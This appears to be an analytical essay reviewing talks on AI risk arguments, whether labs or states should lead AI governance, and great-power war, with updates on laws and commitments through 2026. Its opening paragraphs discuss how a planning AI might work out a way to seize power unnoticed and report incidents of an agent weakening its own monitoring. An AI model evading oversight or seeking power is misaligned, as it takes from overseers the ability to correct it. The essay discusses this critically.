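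In his review, Garfinkel was more sympathetic to the idea that planning makes AI riskier. A system that learns by trial and error would have to make clumsy attempts at seizing power, which people would notice, whereas one that plans could work out a method internally. He didn't know whether neural networks would develop powerful planning on their own. He wrote that the most relevant evidence would be models that do dramatically better when they have more time to think. Since 2024, AI labs have released "reasoning" models that do this.

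*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which none of the leading defences establishes. The OpenAI incidents don't settle the matter. An agent that weakens its own monitoring while doing a routine job has removed a constraint, as the thesis would predict, but this falls far short of trying to disempower humanity.

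### Justification drift

The arguments for worrying about accidents have changed a good deal since Bostrom's book, but the worry has remained. Garfinkel called this pattern "justification drift" and compared it to a car's "check engine" light, because it may be a sign of motivated reasoning. When an audience member asked whether he had seen it happen, he said it had happened to him when he went from worrying about accidents to worrying about instability. He also knew technical researchers who used to worry about an intelligence explosion and now worried about accidents for reasons that didn't depend on one. The LessWrong reader saw the same drift in the case for MIRI's outlook, which increasingly relied on newer arguments, such as the argument that training might produce a system with its own internal goal.

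Garfinkel feared that the movement's social life made such drift more likely. AI is fun to talk about and is a surprising answer to the question of what matters most, and interest in it had become part of the community's culture. Outsiders were unlikely to correct a mistake, because sceptical researchers didn't engage and other doubters were afraid of sounding ignorant. The community also couldn't quickly discover a mistake by watching events, because the long-run future hasn't happened yet.

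People can also change their reasons because they have learned something. One sign of this is that they become less confident when they give up an argument, as Garfinkel did. A questioner in 2020 recalled him saying in the interview that his estimate of the risk had fallen by an order of magnitude, which would mean it was 1 to 10 percent before he lost faith in the classic arguments.

He still felt that "something went wrong, epistemically" in the movement as a whole. He remembered people seriously asking, a few years before 2020, whether it made sense to start a PhD in machine learning, because advanced AI might arrive before they finished. People had since become calmer, though little new evidence had appeared to justify the change. Another participant in Garfinkel's thread remembered a smaller shift in opinion but a good deal of deference. People had long conversations interpreting cryptic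 third-hand remarks, and for a while they worried that "people at OpenAI had short timelines" without knowing which people, or how short.

Garfinkel acknowledged that the calmer views might be wrong. Someone who started a PhD in 2016 had time to finish it, but given the November 2026 forecasts, it is reasonable again to ask whether someone starting one now will.

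## Who should lead on AI governance, and how war between great powers bears on it

Garfinkel hesitated to recommend policies to governments. Leung wanted AI labs, rather than governments, to lead on AI governance, at least while the rules were still being developed.

### What Leung meant by governance

In Leung's view, the norms, processes and institutions of governance exist to solve a collective action problem on a global or transnational scale. In such a problem, everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. For instance, a lab that spends six months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't.

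She admitted that nobody yet knew how safe is safe enough, or who should get the benefits of advanced AI. In the meantime, governance should keep the rules flexible and give enough groups a say. She listed four functions:

- setting rules
- creating shared information, including benchmarks and measurements
- putting the rules into practice, by getting commitments and providing the resources to meet them
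- checking that people do what they promised, and enforcing it

Much of her argument depends on how broad this list is, because companies can't pass laws but can publish benchmarks, make commitments and disclose what they are doing.

### Why labs and not states?

Leung argued that states are ill-equipped to lead in the early stages of AI governance, that private AI labs are better placed, and that labs can have good reasons to lead in the public interest.

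She accepted the usual arguments for states, which are that only they have legitimate political authority, the power to legislate, and a mandate to provide public goods. But she doubted their ability to lead well. Laws treat a technology as fixed, so they go out of date when it changes quickly. Governments also lack the expertise to judge where an uncertain technology is heading, so they either restrict it out of fear or do too little, too late. And the problem is international, but a state's authority ends at its borders.

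Labs have the experts and see new results first, so they can anticipate problems at least a little. The large ones already work across many countries because their staff, suppliers and customers are spread out. But a lab can set rules only for its own products. It has no power over its rivals, and the collective action problem is between rival labs.

A commenter on the EA Forum accused Leung of attacking a straw man, arguing that modern regulation needn't consist of strict rules. A government can set broad principles and leave the details to experts, or let companies do as they like if they can show that they have taken suitable precautions. It can also make senior managers legally responsible. The commenter cited Britain's regulators of fertility treatment and nuclear power as examples. This is a good answer to the complaint that law is slow, because a rule about outcomes can survive a change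 in technology. But the government still needs the expertise to judge companies' evidence.

### What would make a company act well?

Leung assumed only that companies cared about profit, and gave three reasons why this might lead them to act in the public interest.

The first incentive is that bad regulation is expensive. Bans and export controls had cost American biotechnology firms a lot of money, and a firm that voluntarily does what the government would want may avoid rules it likes less. But this incentive works only if firms take the threat of regulation seriously, so it is weaker when the state is weaker, and Leung's case for labs begins with the claim that states regulate badly.

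Her second reason was pressure from the public and from employees, which had recently led Google, Amazon and Microsoft to respond to criticism of their AI work. An audience member pointed out that Google had yielded to its engineers' objections to selling AI to the government, while Microsoft had said it would continue. Leung replied that some companies just don't care about such questions and can get away with it. Google later reversed course, dropping its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

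Companies need working markets and stable politics, so AI labs as a group have no interest in a catastrophe. But each lab keeps the profits from moving fast and shares the danger with everyone else.

Another questioner asked why anyone should trust companies with the biggest problems when they hadn't fixed discriminatory algorithms. Leung thought outside pressure had probably been too weak, and added that people disagreed about how to measure fairness. She saw this as a reason to agree on definitions and benchmarks first, so that critics would know what to demand.

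### The DNA precedent

Leung's best example came from biotechnology. Companies that make DNA to order voluntarily began screening orders in case a customer wanted the material for a malicious purpose. A couple of years later, she said, screening became US policy.

The details make the example less reassuring. Several of the largest companies agreed on a common screening protocol in 2009, and the US government published its guidance in 2010, but both were voluntary. The government did not announce until 2024 that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from companies that screen. The companies led and the government followed, as Leung said. But for well over a decade no federal law stopped a company from skipping the checks, and someone planning an attack needs only one company that does.

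She also mentioned encryption, where products from IBM and RSA Security helped to set American standards. Companies led less clearly in that case, because the government had asked for proposals for a standard in the 1970s and the National Security Agency influenced the design IBM submitted, including its short key.

### Accountability

Leung ended by cautioning that companies alone were not sufficient, because they can't legislate, their interests can diverge from the public's, and independent groups are often needed to monitor them. She wanted governance led by the private sector "but publicly engaged and publicly accountable".

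One audience member agreed with Leung's argument but worried that labs aren't democratic. Leung said it might be worth trading some democracy for speed and better-designed rules. She added that only a handful of labs mattered, so people could lobby their founders directly, and that some founders had said encouraging things in public. She said that what anyone could do if a lab went the wrong way was "a problem that I haven't figured out how to solve". Without such a remedy, it is hard to see how the public could hold labs accountable.

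Leung put more weight on the state in July 2019, in the Future of Life Institute's *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung*. She said governments would eventually have to turn company policies into law, though she felt it was too early for specific ones. She called relying on founders to be good people "not a very robust strategy". She suspected people in her field spent so much time on the labs partly because the staff there were familiar and thought like them.

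A Forum reader later asked whether people at GovAI still agreed with the talk. Markus Anderljung, whose answer appears in *All of MarkusAnderljung's Comments + Replies*, spoke only for himself. His answer mentions the European Commission's proposed AI law, so it dates from April 2021 or later. He wrote that AI policy had become much more prominent and that people better understood which policies were sensible. This made him more skeptical of the claims that states are ill-equipped and that labs are better placed. He preferred to ask who should lead on each issue. Companies might be the best at developing technical standards, but not at reforming antitrust law. He agreed that companies had some incentives to act well, but wasn't sure that these outweighed their other incentives.

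### What labs have done since

The labs have since produced something like the DNA companies' protocol. In September 2023 Anthropic published a framework listing which dangerous abilities it would test its models for and what safeguards each would require. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The British government encouraged the practice before its AI Safety Summit that year by asking seven companies to describe their policies in nine areas of safety, according to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*. A 2025 California law requires large developers to write and publish such a framework.

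This is the sequence Leung hoped for, but competition limits what labs will promise in their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The European Union's law

The EU chose to legislate, and its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to fine their developers from August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice gives the details. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary, but that a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. This arrangement is close to the flexible regulation that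 Leung's critic had described. Anderljung became one of the vice-chairs drafting the code, according to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*.

The law's history partly supports Leung. The Commission proposed it before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Companies also influenced the result a good deal. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the code, but Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, complained that the Commission gave a few American companies privileged access, which those companies used to argue for a weaker text. Tech Policy Press' *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* reported that leading European companies wanted a two-year pause in the obligations.

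### Promises and bills in the United States

The United States has stayed closer to Leung's model. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a nonbinding White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines, which are 31 December for hiring outside auditors and January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

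Two weeks before the companies signed, a coalition of campaign groups had asked the Senate for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Congress has been as slow as Leung would have expected. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The proposals have become more serious since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) compared three of them. The table adds a draft that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers and that Politico published in October.

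| Proposal | Who evaluates the models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | A regulator could block it, though there are no binding federal safety standards | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By refusing the approval needed for release | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block it | Stay in force |
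| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court | Give way to federal law if they govern frontier AI |

Anthropic's draft bill tests Leung's claim that companies which help to shape the rules early will do so in the public interest. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, credits it with good provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. But evaluators would not need a licence, and one critic he quotes expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The bill would require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model might do, but not the harm that releasing it might do. After the criticism, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The company had good reason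 to take part early, as Leung predicted, but that didn't guarantee a bill that was good for everyone else.

The three bills before Congress would provide a way to stop a lab that goes wrong, which Leung couldn't find. They also support her worry about speed, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim, Irwin and Ford say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. So the American government already has more control over releases than the word "voluntary" suggests, even before Congress has passed a law.

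### Tse's case for preventing great-power war

An American law can't make a Chinese lab slow down, and a government that fears a rival may not want its own labs to slow down either. Tse approached AI through this rivalry, focusing on the risk of war between great powers, by which he meant the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China.

Many people think such wars are dying out. Five hundred years ago the great powers were almost always fighting each other. Their wars then became rarer but deadlier until 1945, and after that they became fewer, shorter and less deadly. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has written a history of violence, expects this "Long Peace" to continue. Tse contrasted his view with that of the statistician Nassim Taleb, who thinks that wars with around 10 million casualties happen about once a century. On Taleb's view, 70 years of peace may be only the gap between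 two such wars.

A Forum reader drew a rule of thumb from Taleb's paper: the average wait for a conflict that kills at least X million people is about 14 years times the square root of X, with past deaths scaled up to today's population. For 50 million deaths, that gives 99 years. If such wars occur randomly at a constant rate, a gap at least as long as the 73 years that had passed by 2018 would occur almost half the time. The Long Peace is therefore weak evidence that the world has changed. But the reader also noted that nuclear weapons probably have changed it, by making medium-sized wars less likely and enormous ones more likely.

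Tse also cited a 2015 poll of 50 experts on international relations. Their median estimate was a 5 percent chance that a nuclear conflict between great powers would kill at least 80 million people within 20 years. At a constant rate, this would come to about 23 percent over a century.

Garfinkel doubted that a mid-sized war would matter in the very long run. Part of Tse's answer was that a great-power war might be larger, causing a nuclear winter and mass starvation. He also called such conflict a risk factor because it makes many catastrophes more likely, as smoking does many diseases. Wars speed up technological development, and countries at war accept more danger to get a technology first. India, for instance, began a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China. Countries competing over advanced AI might likewise cut back on safety research to save time. Fear of a future war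 could be enough to cause this, even without any fighting.

He also listed technologies that might themselves cause conflict, including space mining, gene editing and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). One commenter would have ranked AI and biological weapons well above space mining and gene editing.

### What could anyone do about it?

Tse was least sure about this part. Governments already spend heavily on nuclear security, but he thought there were gaps outside the United States and in research that served no particular country's interest. Dialogue might help, but perhaps only where interests are already aligned. His example was five powers, including Japan, Germany and the United States, who were already allies when they chose peace during the Cold War. Trade makes war less attractive to leaders who expect trade to continue, but leaders who expect to lose it may prefer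 to fight now. Arms-control campaigns were too recent to judge.

He therefore mainly recommended more research, starting by identifying which questions mattered most. He suggested the civil service and think tanks to people choosing careers.

Asked about the United Nations, he was sceptical for much the same reasons as Leung. AI was moving quickly and private firms were building much of it, so he expected firms and civil society to respond faster than the UN. He wanted labs to cooperate, and researchers from different countries to meet and agree on principles, as biologists had done for genetic engineering at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Scientists from China and the West have since tried this at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on a list of red lines for AI, though scientists can't promise how an army will use it.

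After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The channel addresses one of Tse's concerns quite directly, since he thought the biggest nuclear danger was accidental use.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but did not say what they were. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on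 human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House had put that in writing.
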